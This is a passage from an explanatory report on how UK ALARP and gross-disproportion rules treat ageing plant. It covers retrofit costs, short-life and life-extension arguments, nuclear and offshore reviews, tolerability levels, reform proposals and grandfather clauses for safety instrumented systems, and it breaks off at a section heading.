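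These duties work best when somebody examines the design before construction starts. Regulators do this for nuclear stations, but in an ordinary factory nobody outside the company might look until something goes wrong, and by then adding a safety measure costs more.

The general duty to employees protects them at work, and nobody works in a plant that is still being designed. The owner might therefore argue that the system was never reasonably practicable while the duty applied, because it already cost £400,000 on the first day of operation. A court could answer that an employer's reasonable steps include those available before opening. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could escape the duty by waiting until compliance became expensive.

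ONR can also respond through enforcement. When deciding what action to take, it can consider a dutyholder's compliance history, previous incidents and degree of co-operation, and how much confidence it has in the company. It treats these as separate from whether the dutyholder is complying with the law. A bad record can bring closer attention or a harsher response, but it does not change the ratio for the missing system, which stays at 7.4.

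Prosecutors can also go back to the original decision, because England and Wales have no time limit for prosecuting offences that can go to the Crown Court, including breaches of the general duties. The owner would have to prove that the system was not reasonably practicable, which would be very difficult if the design file showed that someone had priced it at £100,000 and crossed it out. Under the sentencing guideline for these offences, a fine should take away what the offender gained, in this case £70,000. But the fine would not buy any equipment, so the workers would still have only an alarm. Prosecution also becomes harder with time, as files disappear and companies change hands.

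The remaining reply would change the calculation itself. If an owner's own failure made a measure expensive, the regulator could exclude the extra £300,000 as self-inflicted. The ratio would return to 1.9 and the owner would have to fit the full system, whatever it now cost. This would remove the incentive entirely, and it resembles rules that regulators already apply. HSE will not let an owner claim for a shutdown that better scheduling would have avoided. Oil & Gas UK rejects the argument that a broken safety measure has become too expensive to reinstate.

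Neither rule goes quite this far. HSE's scheduling rule concerns costs that the owner can still avoid, and the Oil & Gas UK rule concerns a measure that the installation once had. Nothing in HSE's or ONR's guidance on costs excludes an expense because an earlier mistake caused it, and starting from the current situation suggests that such an expense counts. An owner told to leave it out would have a strong argument that the regulator had gone beyond its own guidance.

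There are also practical objections. Someone would have to establish what the system would have cost decades ago, and whether a competent designer would have known about it. A company that bought the plant in good faith would have to pay for a system the seller saved money by omitting. The £300,000 might also prevent more deaths if the owner spent it elsewhere on the same site. Punishing the original decision through the courts, while using today's costs to decide whether to add the system, avoids some of these problems, but the workers may stay less safe than they should have been.

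Existing rules already narrow that gap where the missing system was established good practice when the plant was built. HSE does not let a dutyholder use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against relevant good practice, so a ratio of 7.4 would not be enough to justify leaving the system out. The owner would need a site-specific engineering case that the system could not reasonably be installed. The owner's advantage also ends when the reactor needs replacing, because the owner is then back at the design stage, where the shutdown system costs £100,000. In its withdrawn guidance on major chemical sites, HSE expected some of the larger reductions in risk to come when owners replaced worn-out plant with safer alternatives.

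## Remaining life and life extension

The reactor example assumed that both plants would run for another 40 years, but plants whose owners resist a retrofit often have much less time left. The owners pay for the equipment, the survey and the shutdown at the start, while the safety benefit comes year by year and stops when the plant closes.

### How a short life changes the calculation

Suppose the owner of the working plant intends to close it in five years. The automatic shutdown system still costs £400,000 and still prevents harm worth £1,800 a year. At the 1.5% rate, five years of that benefit are worth

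£1,800 × (1 − 1.015⁻⁵) ÷ 0.015 ≈ £8,600.

The ratio of cost to benefit rises from 7.4 to 46. The table shows the same calculation for other closing dates and for the £30,000 alarm that gives half the benefit.

| Years left | Benefit of full system | Cost ÷ benefit | Benefit of alarm | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | £54,000 | 7.4 | £27,000 | 1.1 |
| 20 | £31,000 | 13 | £15,000 | 1.9 |
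| 10 | £17,000 | 24 | £8,300 | 3.6 |
| 5 | £8,600 | 46 | £4,300 | 7.0 |

If gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, the owner must fit the full system only when the plant has about 27 years or more left. If it begins at 3, the owner never has to, because even if the plant ran for ever the benefit would be only £120,000 and the cost would be 3.3 times that. HSE's lower discount rates for the distant future would matter only if the plant lasted more than 150 years. The owner must buy the alarm even when the plant has much less time left, as little as four years at a factor of 10 and a little over 12 at a factor of 3.

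Installation time raises the ratio. If the full system took two of the five remaining years to design and install, it would protect the workers for only three, and the ratio would be nearly 80. An owner who delays assessing a retrofit also shortens the time it could protect workers, which strengthens the case against installing it.

Some measures cost money every year instead of all at once. Extra inspections that cost £3,000 a year and removed a quarter of the risk would prevent harm worth £500 a year. They would cost about six times the benefit whether the plant had five years left or 40, so a short remaining life is a weak reason for cutting inspection or maintenance.

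The table is also based on a constant chance of an accident as the plant ages. If corrosion had made the explosion five times as likely, the five-year ratio would fall from 46 to about 9. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would then have to fit the system even for those last few years.

### When ONR accepts the argument

ONR tells its inspectors what to expect when a nuclear operator uses a short remaining life in its ALARP argument. The remaining life must be short relative to the design life, and the operator must keep monitoring the plant carefully and update its ALARP demonstration with current data and standards. The risk must stay below the upper limit of tolerability. ONR expects an operator above that limit to stop unless there is no safer alternative. ONR may accept the argument if the end of life is "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years away.

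These conditions are stricter than the calculation alone. With 20 years left, the reactor plant's ratio is 13, so at a factor of 10 the owner could refuse the system. Under ONR's conditions 20 years would normally be too long to count as a short life. The guide gives no substitute period to use in the calculation, but an owner who had to assume 40 years would be back at 7.4 and would have to pay. (A chemical plant answers to HSE, so ONR's conditions would not bind this owner directly.)

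The word "irrevocably" matters most. A board can reverse an announcement that a plant will close in 2031. A closure date is closer to irrevocable if it is set by law or by the wear of a component that nobody can replace.

ONR refers inspectors to a separate guide on SFAIRP for the case law on time. In *Edwards*, the court held that the owner must weigh risk against sacrifice before the accident. A court would therefore probably look at the closing date the owner really expected when it rejected the measure. An owner who told the inspector that the installation would close in five years while the board was discussing fifteen would struggle to meet the burden of proof.

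ONR is about to replace the principles behind this advice, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which it last revised in January 2020. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation on a new edition closed on 18 September 2026, and the final version is due in December.

ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) treats an ageing plant with eroded safety margins as one kind of "time at risk", a period in which the danger is higher than normal. An operator may cite a definitive shutdown date, but only as part of a broader justification, so the reactor owner could not rely on the figure of 46 alone. ONR would also expect the operator to consider contingency measures, such as stronger emergency arrangements for the period.

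### Pleading a short life and then extending it

Suppose the owner refuses the system because the plant has five years left, then extends the plant's life five years at a time until it has run for 30 years from the first refusal. If the owner had counted all 30 years at the start, the benefit would have been £43,000 and the ratio 9.3, so at a factor of 10 the law would have required the system. Because each decision counts only five years, the ratio is 46 all six times and the owner never fits the system.

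If an owner rejected a safety measure only because the installation was due to close, extending the installation's life ought to reopen that decision. The duty to reduce risk continues for as long as the installation operates.

An operator might still cite the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for nuclear operators and regulators. Under Principle 7, both sides should keep to agreed positions unless the relevant circumstances have changed. Its examples of change include new requirements, new technology and lessons from operating experience, but not a longer life. However, the list is only illustrative, and it would be perverse to hold a regulator to a concession after the operator had abandoned the reason for it.

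Reopening the decision achieves little if the owner repeats the calculation with the new closing date. The calculation excludes the years the plant has already run without the system, so the next five years give the same answer as the last five did. A regulator has to reject the new date, or at least not treat it as fixed. ONR's condition that the date be irrevocable allows this, since an owner who has already moved the date once can hardly call the next one irrevocable.

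ONR's draft principles add a warning about operators who repeatedly extend a period of higher risk. It refers to operators who fail to finish the work that would return the risk to normal, which fits a late repair better than a plant whose owner has decided to keep it open. The final version could usefully cover both cases.

The owner can also count the chance of an extension from the outset. If the owner thinks the plant is equally likely to close after five years or run for 30, the expected benefit of the full system is about £26,000, and the ratio of cost to benefit is 15. At a factor of 10, the owner can still refuse the system unless the longer life is about 90% likely. At a factor of 3, a one-in-three chance of the longer life is enough to justify the alarm. Using honest probabilities therefore helps to justify cheap measures but does very little for expensive ones, which is a good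 argument for ONR's blunter rule.

The profit from extending the plant's life may be far greater than the cost of the system. The plant makes £28,000 a day, so £400,000 is about two weeks' profit, and a five-year extension would bring in some £50 million. This profit does not count in the ALARP test, because the operator's finances are irrelevant, whether an operator cites poverty to avoid a measure or an inspector cites high profits to require one.

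Keeping an installation open also postpones the cost of demolition. At a discount rate of 3.5%, delaying a £10 million demolition by five years saves the owner about £1.6 million in present value. ONR typically does not accept discounting of future costs as a justification for delaying decommissioning, and it expects operators to compare the risks of doing the work with the risks of leaving the hazard in place.

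### Periodic safety reviews

Nuclear site licences require operators to carry out periodic safety reviews, normally every ten years. According to ONR, these reviews cover all the important aspects of safety, including the plant, its safety analysis, management and culture. The operator compares the plant with modern standards, checks whether the original design assumptions still hold, and considers whether enough margin remains for future operation.

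If the reactor owner had to carry out such reviews, it would do about three during the plant's 30 years. Reviewers at the second could see that the owner had refused the shutdown system 15 years earlier because the plant was about to close, and could ask what else it had refused for the same reason.

The main gap is the time between reviews, because an operator can move a closing date several times in ten years. A review that accepts the latest date without question will produce the same ratio again. ONR therefore also needs to examine each extension when the operator proposes it.

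The engineering consultancy Jacobs wrote *Beyond Design Life Expectations Phase 2 Technical Report* (2020) for ONR. The report covers mechanical equipment that has outlasted its design life, and separates the questions that usually belong in a periodic review from those that need their own submission to ONR. Where safety margins are small, Jacobs considers it reasonable to use more advanced methods that draw on the loads the equipment has actually carried. For example, a valve designed to open 1,000 times may have opened only 300 times in 40 years, or as many as 3,000.

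Jacobs also found that ONR's advice on the subject was scattered across its principles and guides, and recommended a single document. Guidance from other high-hazard industries was more detailed on obsolete equipment, on tracking data over time and on organisational problems.

Periodic safety reviews can vary in quality. In October 2026, ONR's chief inspector listed the need to improve Sizewell B's review among the industry's weak points, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

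### The advanced gas-cooled reactors

The closing dates of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, most of which began generating in the 1970s and 1980s, have changed many times. Hartlepool started up in 1983, and its owner, EDF, has postponed its closure repeatedly since 2010.

| When EDF set the date | Closing date | Approximate years left |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2024 | 8 |
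| 2023 | 2026 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2027 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2028 | 2½ |
| By September 2026 | 2030 | 4 |

The latest date comes from World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). Every date in the table was less than ten years away when EDF set it, so each would have met the ten-year part of ONR's condition, but none was irrevocable. An engineer who weighed a retrofit in 2010 would have counted nine years of benefit, but the benefit will last 20 years if the station closes in 2030. Counting nine years instead of 20 roughly doubles the ratio of cost to benefit.

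The dates alone do not show that EDF refused any upgrade because of them. Hartlepool's longer life has not brought it lighter supervision either. nuclear-news reports that ONR has moved the site into "significantly enhanced regulatory attention" for safety.

The graphite core physically limits the reactors' life. It is made of thousands of bricks that slow the neutrons and form the channels for the fuel and control rods. Radiation gradually makes the bricks lose weight and crack. If enough of them cracked, an earthquake might distort the channels and stop the control rods from dropping in to shut the reactor down. The core cannot be replaced, so no retrofit would restore the original margin at any price. The operator can only inspect the bricks, limit how long the reactor runs, and strengthen other ways of shutting it down, for example with control rods that have extra joints so they can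 enter a bent channel.

At Hunterston B in Scotland, inspections in 2018 found that cracks were appearing in one reactor faster than EDF had predicted. That reactor stayed shut until August 2020. ONR had allowed the station's other reactor to restart a year earlier, but only for about four months before the next inspection. The station closed in January 2022, although EDF had previously planned to run it until 2023.

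This is better than relying on a closing date. The operator had to justify each period of operation with fresh evidence about the bricks, so the station could not run for long on the basis of an optimistic forecast of its life.

Forecasts of remaining life can also be too long. In 2015 EDF extended the planned life of Dungeness B, in Kent, to 2028. The station stopped generating in 2018 and never restarted, and EDF announced its closure in 2021. If an engineer had justified a retrofit in 2015 by counting 13 years of benefit, it would have delivered about three. Owners who argue for short lives can fairly cite cases like this, though they rarely bear the consequences when a forecast is too short.

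### Ageing installations in the North Sea

Designers of North Sea platforms typically planned for 20 to 25 years of service, but many platforms have run for much longer. Between 2011 and 2013, HSE examined how operators were dealing with this in an inspection campaign called Key Programme 4. In its 2014 report, HSE wanted operators to do more to forecast how their equipment would deteriorate, instead of relying on its present condition, which alone does not show whether the equipment will last through an extension.

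HSE still finds similar problems on floating units, the moored vessels that process or store oil at sea, some of which are beyond their original design life. *Integrity management of FPSOs/FSUs* (HSE, 2025) reports that inspectors found hulls corroded beyond the design allowance, and operators who had not revised the loading limits to match. Some operators had deferred maintenance so often that the backlog had become "insurmountable". Others had lost knowledge of their vessel through staff turnover or a change of owner, or could no longer get spares for old control systems.

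Deferring maintenance follows the same reasoning as the five-year argument. Each delay looks sensible to a manager who expects the field to close soon, but if the field stays open, the next manager takes over a vessel that is in worse condition and will cost more to repair.

HSE expects a formal assessment before an installation operates beyond its original design life. The operator must re-evaluate all major accident risks and show that the installation's integrity is as high as is reasonably practicable. Depending on the result, the operator may need to revise its safety case, the documented argument that the risks are under control, and submit it to HSE's offshore regulator for acceptance.

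Offshore operators must carry out a thorough review of the safety case at least every five years, and this review covers later extensions. It must take account of ageing and confirm that the safety case will probably remain adequate until the next review. Nuclear sites are usually reviewed every ten years, so an offshore operator has less time to change a closing date unnoticed.

HSE also wants designers to plan for ageing. A vessel that will stay on station for decades without dry-docking needs safe access for inspection and, as it gets older, more maintenance workers. Those workers need beds and lifeboat places, which are much easier to provide before the vessel leaves the yard.

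A short-life assumption can also apply to a single part, where it may be easier to forget. On Shell's Brent Charlie platform, pipework installed for short-term use stayed in place for seven years without adequate inspection or maintenance and corroded severely, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. It failed in May 2017, releasing about 1,750 kilograms of gas and crude oil into a confined space and putting more than 170 workers at risk of a fire or explosion. Poorly maintained ventilation increased the danger.

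HSE now expects operators of floating units to record every repair with a defined life, and to inspect, review and replace it as necessary.

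## Whether older plant may run at risks that new plant could not

High retrofit costs and a short remaining life can excuse an owner from fitting a safety measure, but the hazard stays. People who work at an old plant, or live beside it, may then face a risk that the law would not allow at a new one. The argument for allowing this is short:

1. The owner must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and need go no further.
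2. A measure that is reasonably practicable on a new plant can be grossly disproportionate on an existing one.
3. So an old plant can comply with the law at a higher risk than a new plant could.

ONR accepts in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that "older facilities may meet the ALARP requirement at higher risks than new ones".

The argument does not work where a duty is absolute, as with the legal limits on radiation dose. Where it does work, it puts no ceiling on the extra risk. Under the gross disproportion test, the most risk an owner can leave in place by refusing one measure is

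deaths per year = yearly cost of the measure ÷ (disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality).

With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner of the existing fuel store must fit the £80,000-a-year valve only if it would prevent at least 80,000 ÷ (10 × 2,000,000) = 0.004 deaths a year. It would prevent 0.0025, so the owner may refuse it. If the valve cost £2 million a year, the threshold would be 0.1, and the owner could refuse a measure that saved almost one life every ten years. This test lets owners leave more risk in plants that are more expensive to improve, so the upper limit on risk has to come from the tolerability framework.

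### Basic Safety Levels and Objectives

For nuclear sites, ONR has used the tolerability bands to set nine numerical targets for quantities such as a worker's yearly radiation dose or the chance of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, above which ONR considers the risk unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it considers the risk broadly acceptable. For people who work with radiation, the level is 20 millisieverts a year and the objective is 1. For anyone off the site, the level is 1 and the objective is 0.02. Those two levels are also the legal dose limits, but the other targets are only ONR policy.

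ONR applies the targets differently to new and existing facilities:

| Risk | New facility | Existing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Above the level | ONR expects the designer to bring the risk below the level | ONR expects urgent action, and expects the operator to stop if there is a safer alternative |
| Between the level and the objective | The designer aims for the objective and may fall short only where reaching it is not reasonably practicable | The operator compares the plant with modern standards and closes each gap unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
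| Below the objective | ONR does not usually seek more, though the legal duty continues | The same |

HSE tolerates a risk to members of the public of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a hundred times the risk it regards as broadly acceptable (1 in a million a year). So in principle an old plant could comply with the law at up to a hundred times the risk that the designer of a new one aims for. ONR also expects a new reactor design to be at least as safe as comparable reactors already operating or under construction anywhere in the world, but owners of existing reactors have no such target.

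The objectives can also change. In 2006 regulators lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. Fingleton points out that their estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly. A plant could therefore have met an objective one year and missed it the next without becoming more dangerous. But the operator of an old plant that misses an objective only has to show that meeting it is not reasonably practicable.

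### When an old plant has to stop

The legal duty is to do what is reasonably practicable, and no law requires the remaining risk to be tolerable. Tolerability is a policy that regulators use to decide where to direct their attention. ONR therefore accepts that a risk can be ALARP and still unacceptable. Suppose each worker at an old plant has a 1 in 800 chance of dying in an accident every year, above the limit of 1 in 1,000, and every remaining improvement would be grossly disproportionate. The operator may have done everything the 1974 Act requires, but ONR would still expect the plant to stop operating.

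HSE reached a similar result by different reasoning. In its withdrawn guidance on major chemical sites, HSE told inspectors that an operator cannot demonstrate ALARP when the risk is intolerable, and must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". On that view the operator in the example is breaking the law. ONR's view fits the Act better, since the Act contains no limit of tolerability. Someone could argue that closing the plant is itself a safety measure the operator has failed to take, but a court would then have to weigh the loss of the whole business against the risk, and the operator might win.

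ONR can stop a plant without proving that anyone has broken the law. Section 22 of the 1974 Act lets an inspector prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. ONR can also withhold a permission that the operator needs under its site licence.

Some facilities may continue operating above a Basic Safety Level for a while, provided the level is not also a legal limit. The operator must show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk further in the short term and have a clear plan to reduce it as soon as possible. ONR expects a very high disproportion factor in these cases and assumes that more improvements will probably be reasonably practicable. Meanwhile, it considers whether to shut the facility or restrict its operations.

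A power reactor would seldom meet those conditions, because its operator can usually cut the risk by shutting it down. But a store full of radioactive waste, such as the oldest ponds and silos at Sellafield in Cumbria, remains hazardous whether or not anyone is working there. Emptying such a store can raise the risk for a time, so ONR judges the whole job instead of its most dangerous year. It also expects periodic safety reviews of these stores to consider how long they will last and how long a replacement would take to design and build. An operator that leaves this too late may have no safer alternative, so its own poor planning would give it a reason to continue using the old store.

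Owners of ageing power stations sometimes argue that the country needs the electricity. ONR currently holds that it has neither the authority nor the knowledge to weigh "keeping the lights on". It can consider whether a decision would move risk to another site, but only when deciding what action to take, not when judging whether a risk is ALARP.

### Accidents that could kill many people

Limits on individual risk do little to restrain a plant like the fuel store, where an explosion with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would kill 50 people. If those 50 could be any of 5,000 neighbours, depending on the wind and the time of day, the average neighbour's risk is 1 in a million a year, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. But the store still poses what regulators call a societal risk, because it causes 0.005 deaths a year on average and a single accident would devastate the town.

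Under a policy recorded in its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It wanted owners to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily in the short term, and left larger reductions until owners replaced the plant. It also used a milder label for the worst societal risks ("uncomfortably high") than for the worst individual risks ("intolerable").

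This policy helped old sites most. The developer of a new store can choose a site away from houses, but an old store may have stood in open fields until a town grew around it, and the owner can move it only by rebuilding it. Waiting for replacement makes sense if the plant will be replaced, but HSE set no date for replacement, and an owner can keep extending a plant's useful life.

The policy did not remove the legal duty to protect neighbours. HSE's circular for major-hazards inspectors, now also withdrawn, told owners of major-hazard sites to look for measures beyond good practice. An owner could therefore have identified a reasonably practicable measure, declined to fit it, heard nothing from HSE and still faced prosecution after an explosion. Owners have even less reason to rely on the guidance now that HSE has withdrawn it. ONR has no comparable exemption for nuclear sites. It applies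 the same levels and objectives to its target for accidents that kill 100 or more people as to its other targets.

### Standards that tighten over time

*Baker v Quantum*, the leading case on how courts treat rising standards, gives an owner only limited support for arguing that a plant which met the accepted standard when it opened cannot become illegal just because the standard has changed.

The case concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who lost hearing before 1990 after exposure to noise of 85 to 90 decibels. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, records that Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971 to 1989. A government code of practice from 1972 treated 90 decibels as the limit. The workers relied partly on section 29 of the *Factories Act 1961*, which required employers to make and keep workplaces safe, so far as was reasonably practicable.

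The Court of Appeal decided that "safe" did not depend on what people regarded as an acceptable risk at the time, and held employers liable under the section from January 1978. The UK Supreme Court allowed the employers' appeal by three votes to two. The majority judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the period. According to O'Leary's *Loud & clear?*, this overruled *Larner v British Steel*, which had governed the section since the 1990s.

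An owner who followed a recognised standard in 1980 can use *Baker* to resist a claim about conditions in 1980. But if "safe" depends on knowledge at the time, a machine that was safe in 1980 can be unsafe now even if it is unchanged. *Baker* is therefore a much better defence of an owner's past conduct than of continuing to run old plant. It was also a civil claim for damages under an older statute, and the court did not decide how much an owner must spend on a retrofit.

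### Whether it is fair to the neighbours

Suppose one family lives beside an old chemical plant and another beside a new one. Each member of the first family has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant, and each member of the second has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Over 40 years, the risks add up to about 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,500. Both annual risks are within the band that HSE tolerates, but the first family bears five times the risk. They had no say in the old plant's design and get no compensation for its faults, and the high cost of improving it is the owner's responsibility.

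HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* recognised both that people can claim a certain level of protection as a right, whatever it costs, and that there is a case for comparing costs with benefits. The tolerability framework combines the two by giving everyone the same claim to a risk below the upper limit and letting cost affect how far below it their risk is. The first family can therefore demand that their risk stay below 1 in 10,000, but not that it equal the second family's.

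A common defence of this arrangement, that the money for an expensive retrofit would save more lives elsewhere, holds only if somebody spends it there. The owner of the old reactor plant who fits the £30,000 alarm instead of the £400,000 shutdown system keeps the other £370,000, and the ALARP test does not require the owner to spend it on safety.

The stronger defence is that requiring equal risk would often mean closing or rebuilding old plants, which is expensive and can itself cause deaths. If the owner of the fuel store rebuilt it for £20 million so that it could have the valve, halving the chance of an explosion would prevent 0.0025 deaths a year. That is worth about £150,000 over 40 years, so the cost would be more than 130 times the benefit. If the work occupied 300 people for a year, it would cause 0.014 deaths on average at the construction industry's 1999/00 death rate. The new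 store would have to run for nearly six years to prevent that many deaths. Closing the store without replacing it might put more fuel tankers on the roads and move the risk to people who live elsewhere.

These costs justify some inequality in risk, but not indefinitely. A family that bears the extra risk until a known closing date sacrifices less than one living beside a plant whose life is extended every five years. Some neighbours may have paid less for their houses because of the plant, which is a kind of compensation, but this does not help people who lived there before it opened.

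### The 2025 and 2026 reform proposals

The proposals on ALARP would affect old plant as well as new, although the government's nuclear reforms are mainly about new building. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes the regulators' changes as a way to speed up licensing for new technologies and construction.

Fingleton's Taskforce recommended that ministers direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" not to. At today's levels this would make little difference to old plants, whose risks tend to be above the objectives, but it would do more if ministers also raised the objectives. Fingleton cites international advice that a single planned source should expose the public to no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year, which is 15 times ONR's objective.

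His proposal to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality could matter much more. In the reactor example, every measure costs more than its benefit. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs must not exceed benefits, neither owner would have to fit the full system, and the owner of the existing plant could refuse the alarm too. The gap between old and new would close because the new plant had become less safe. (Fingleton did not propose a fixed factor, and he wanted the test to reflect the nature of the hazard and the number of people at risk.)

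One item on his list would particularly help old plants, because it would have regulators and courts consider whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". The owner of an ageing power station could then argue that an expensive retrofit would force the station to close, which would make the owner's ability to pay part of the test again.

The UK government's version is more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised that their definition of gross disproportion would maintain the protection of workers and the public. A definition that let the owner refuse the alarm would break that promise. Ministers also ruled out changing the legal dose limits or the tolerability framework.

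Ministers also plan to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in carrying out its functions. ONR could then take account of the need to maintain electricity supply, which it now refuses to weigh, when deciding whether an ageing station may continue operating. The effect will depend largely on whether Parliament keeps these considerations separate from the ALARP judgement, as ONR does with its existing wider factors.

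The ways-of-working principles that the UK government published in November 2025 impose no new requirements and have no separate rule for existing plant. They warn organisations against "ratcheting up" requirements, and advise them to ask for less evidence when a risk is hard to distinguish from those of everyday life. An operator could use this advice to resist a long study of a trivial gap against modern standards, but it would be little help to one whose plant is close to a Basic Safety Level.

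Critics disagree about whether the reforms go too far or move too slowly. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), the academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the government's drive to deregulate rests on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. Their point about trade-offs is especially strong for old plant, because an owner who spends less on retrofits usually leaves more risk in place, while a designer of new plant may find a change that is both safer and cheaper.

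The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, has the opposite complaint, that reform is too slow. It found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September 2026, and that some work on defining risk was more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech in May but gave very little detail (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, 2026).

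## Exemptions for existing safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants, refineries and oil platforms rely on automatic trips to prevent many of their worst accidents. In the earlier reactor example, a sensor measures the temperature, a logic unit compares it with a limit, and a valve empties the reactor if it gets too hot. Engineers call this combination a safety instrumented system. Most process plants are older than the two main standards for such systems, both from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers every industry and dates from 1998, and IEC 61511 adapted it for process plants in 2003.

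A standard can include a grandfather clause, which lets equipment built to an earlier standard stay in use without meeting the new one in full. The simplest such clause depends only on the age of the equipment, whereas ALARP depends on what the owner can reasonably do now. If a £500 sensor would make a 30-year-old trip ten times as reliable, an owner with an age-based exemption could choose not to fit it, but ALARP would almost certainly require it. The clauses for safety instrumented systems add a condition about safety, and engineers disagree about how much of an exemption remains.

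IEC 61511 grades each trip by its safety integrity level (SIL), which reflects how likely the trip is to fail when needed. For trips needed no more than about once a year, a SIL 1 trip fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100, a SIL 2 trip between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, a SIL 3 trip between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a SIL 4 trip between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 makes the accident it guards against a hundred times rarer, which engineers call a hundredfold risk reduction. Most trips on a process plant are SIL 1 or 2, according to HSE's guide for offshore inspectors, *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*.

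### From American regulation to the international standard

The clause began in the process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued in 1992. Paragraph (d)(3)(iii) lets employers keep equipment built to codes or practices no longer in general use, but they must determine and document that it is "designed, maintained, inspected, tested, and operating in a safe manner".

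The International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineers' association, put a similar clause in the 1996 edition of its standard, ISA 84. OSHA had specifically asked for it, according to the consultant Angela Summers's article *Can you safely grandfather your SIS?* (Chemical Processing, 2005). In 2004 the United States adopted IEC 61511 as the new ISA 84, and the only difference was clause 1y. This clause repeats OSHA's condition almost word for word, but it covers any system that predates the standard and leaves out the words "and document".

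The international standard gained such a clause, 5.2.5.4, only in its second edition in 2016. IEC (2020) explained that people had commonly misunderstood "grandfathering" to mean that they need do nothing about old systems, so the new clause refers to "existing systems" instead. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, approved the edition as *EN 61511-1* (2017) and gave countries until April 2020 to withdraw conflicting standards. The British version is BS EN 61511.

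The cut-off is the standard's publication date, so it moves with each edition. A trip installed to the first edition in 2010 became an existing system in 2016.

Britain therefore used IEC 61511 for more than a decade without a grandfather clause, and HSE relied on ALARP instead. HSE's *Guidance for retrospective application*, written for major chemical sites, recognises the standard as relevant good practice and says owners of existing plant should adopt it so far as is reasonably practicable. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, gave similar advice in *Legacy Systems* (2009). Owners need not replace a system just because a new standard has appeared, but they should be able to show that their precautions are adequate in light of it.

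### What the owner has to determine

ISA's technical report on the 2004 standard reduced the determination to two questions. How much risk reduction does the plant need from the trip, and does the trip deliver it? The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011) turns these into a fuller review, which runs roughly as follows:

1. List the plant's hazards, including any that have no trip.
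2. Work out how much risk reduction each trip has to provide.
3. Use test, maintenance and failure records to estimate how much it does provide.
4. Compare the two, and compare the management of the trips with the modern standard.
5. Draw up an action plan that deals with the most serious shortfalls first.

The review starts from hazards because a list of existing trips would miss any hazard that the original designers overlooked. The Association wants operators and maintenance staff to take part, since they know how often a trip has acted and how it has failed.

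A full numerical assessment of every trip is expensive, but the Association expects one on plants where an accident would be serious or the risk is high. Elsewhere, the owner can assess a representative sample in detail and judge the rest by discussion, provided the judgement rests on recorded evidence. If a trip in the sample falls short, the owner should consider whether others have the same weakness and assess more of them.

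HSE also accepts a sample as a starting point for major chemical sites. In its offshore guide, HSE recognises that trips older than the standards may never have had a formal assessment, and that a SIL assessment may be impracticable for some old equipment. But inspectors should be concerned if the owner has not compared the equipment with modern requirements (a gap analysis).

The estimate of what the trip provides is usually the hardest part. A broken trip gives no sign of its condition until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average, which gives the approximation

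probability of failure when needed ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2.

To reduce risk a hundredfold, a trip tested yearly can fail no more than 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. Proving this with 95% confidence takes about 150 years of faultless service, so a single trip's own history is hardly ever enough. Passing every test for 20 years would show, with the same confidence, only that the trip fails less than about 0.15 times a year, which corresponds to about a thirteenfold reduction. In *Does Your Existing SIS Get the Job Done?* (Chemical Processing, 2018), Summers suggests that owners pool the records of similar instruments, including those used for ordinary control. Eight similar trips with clean 20-year records would be enough if they operate in similar conditions.

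Many owners do not have such records. The Association found that owners of old systems generally do not collect reliability data on individual items, and reported that HSE wanted better records after the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot. Old drawings can also be wrong. *Applying IEC 61511 to legacy systems* describes how the engineering company ABB tested a client's old trips and found that earlier modifications had made some of the documents inaccurate.

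An explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers in April 2004. Six months later OSHA cited the company for, among other things, failing to document that it complied with the 1996 edition of ISA 84 and failing to determine the SILs its systems needed. An owner who relied on the grandfather clause without a hazard analysis could have faced the same citation.

### An old trip that falls short

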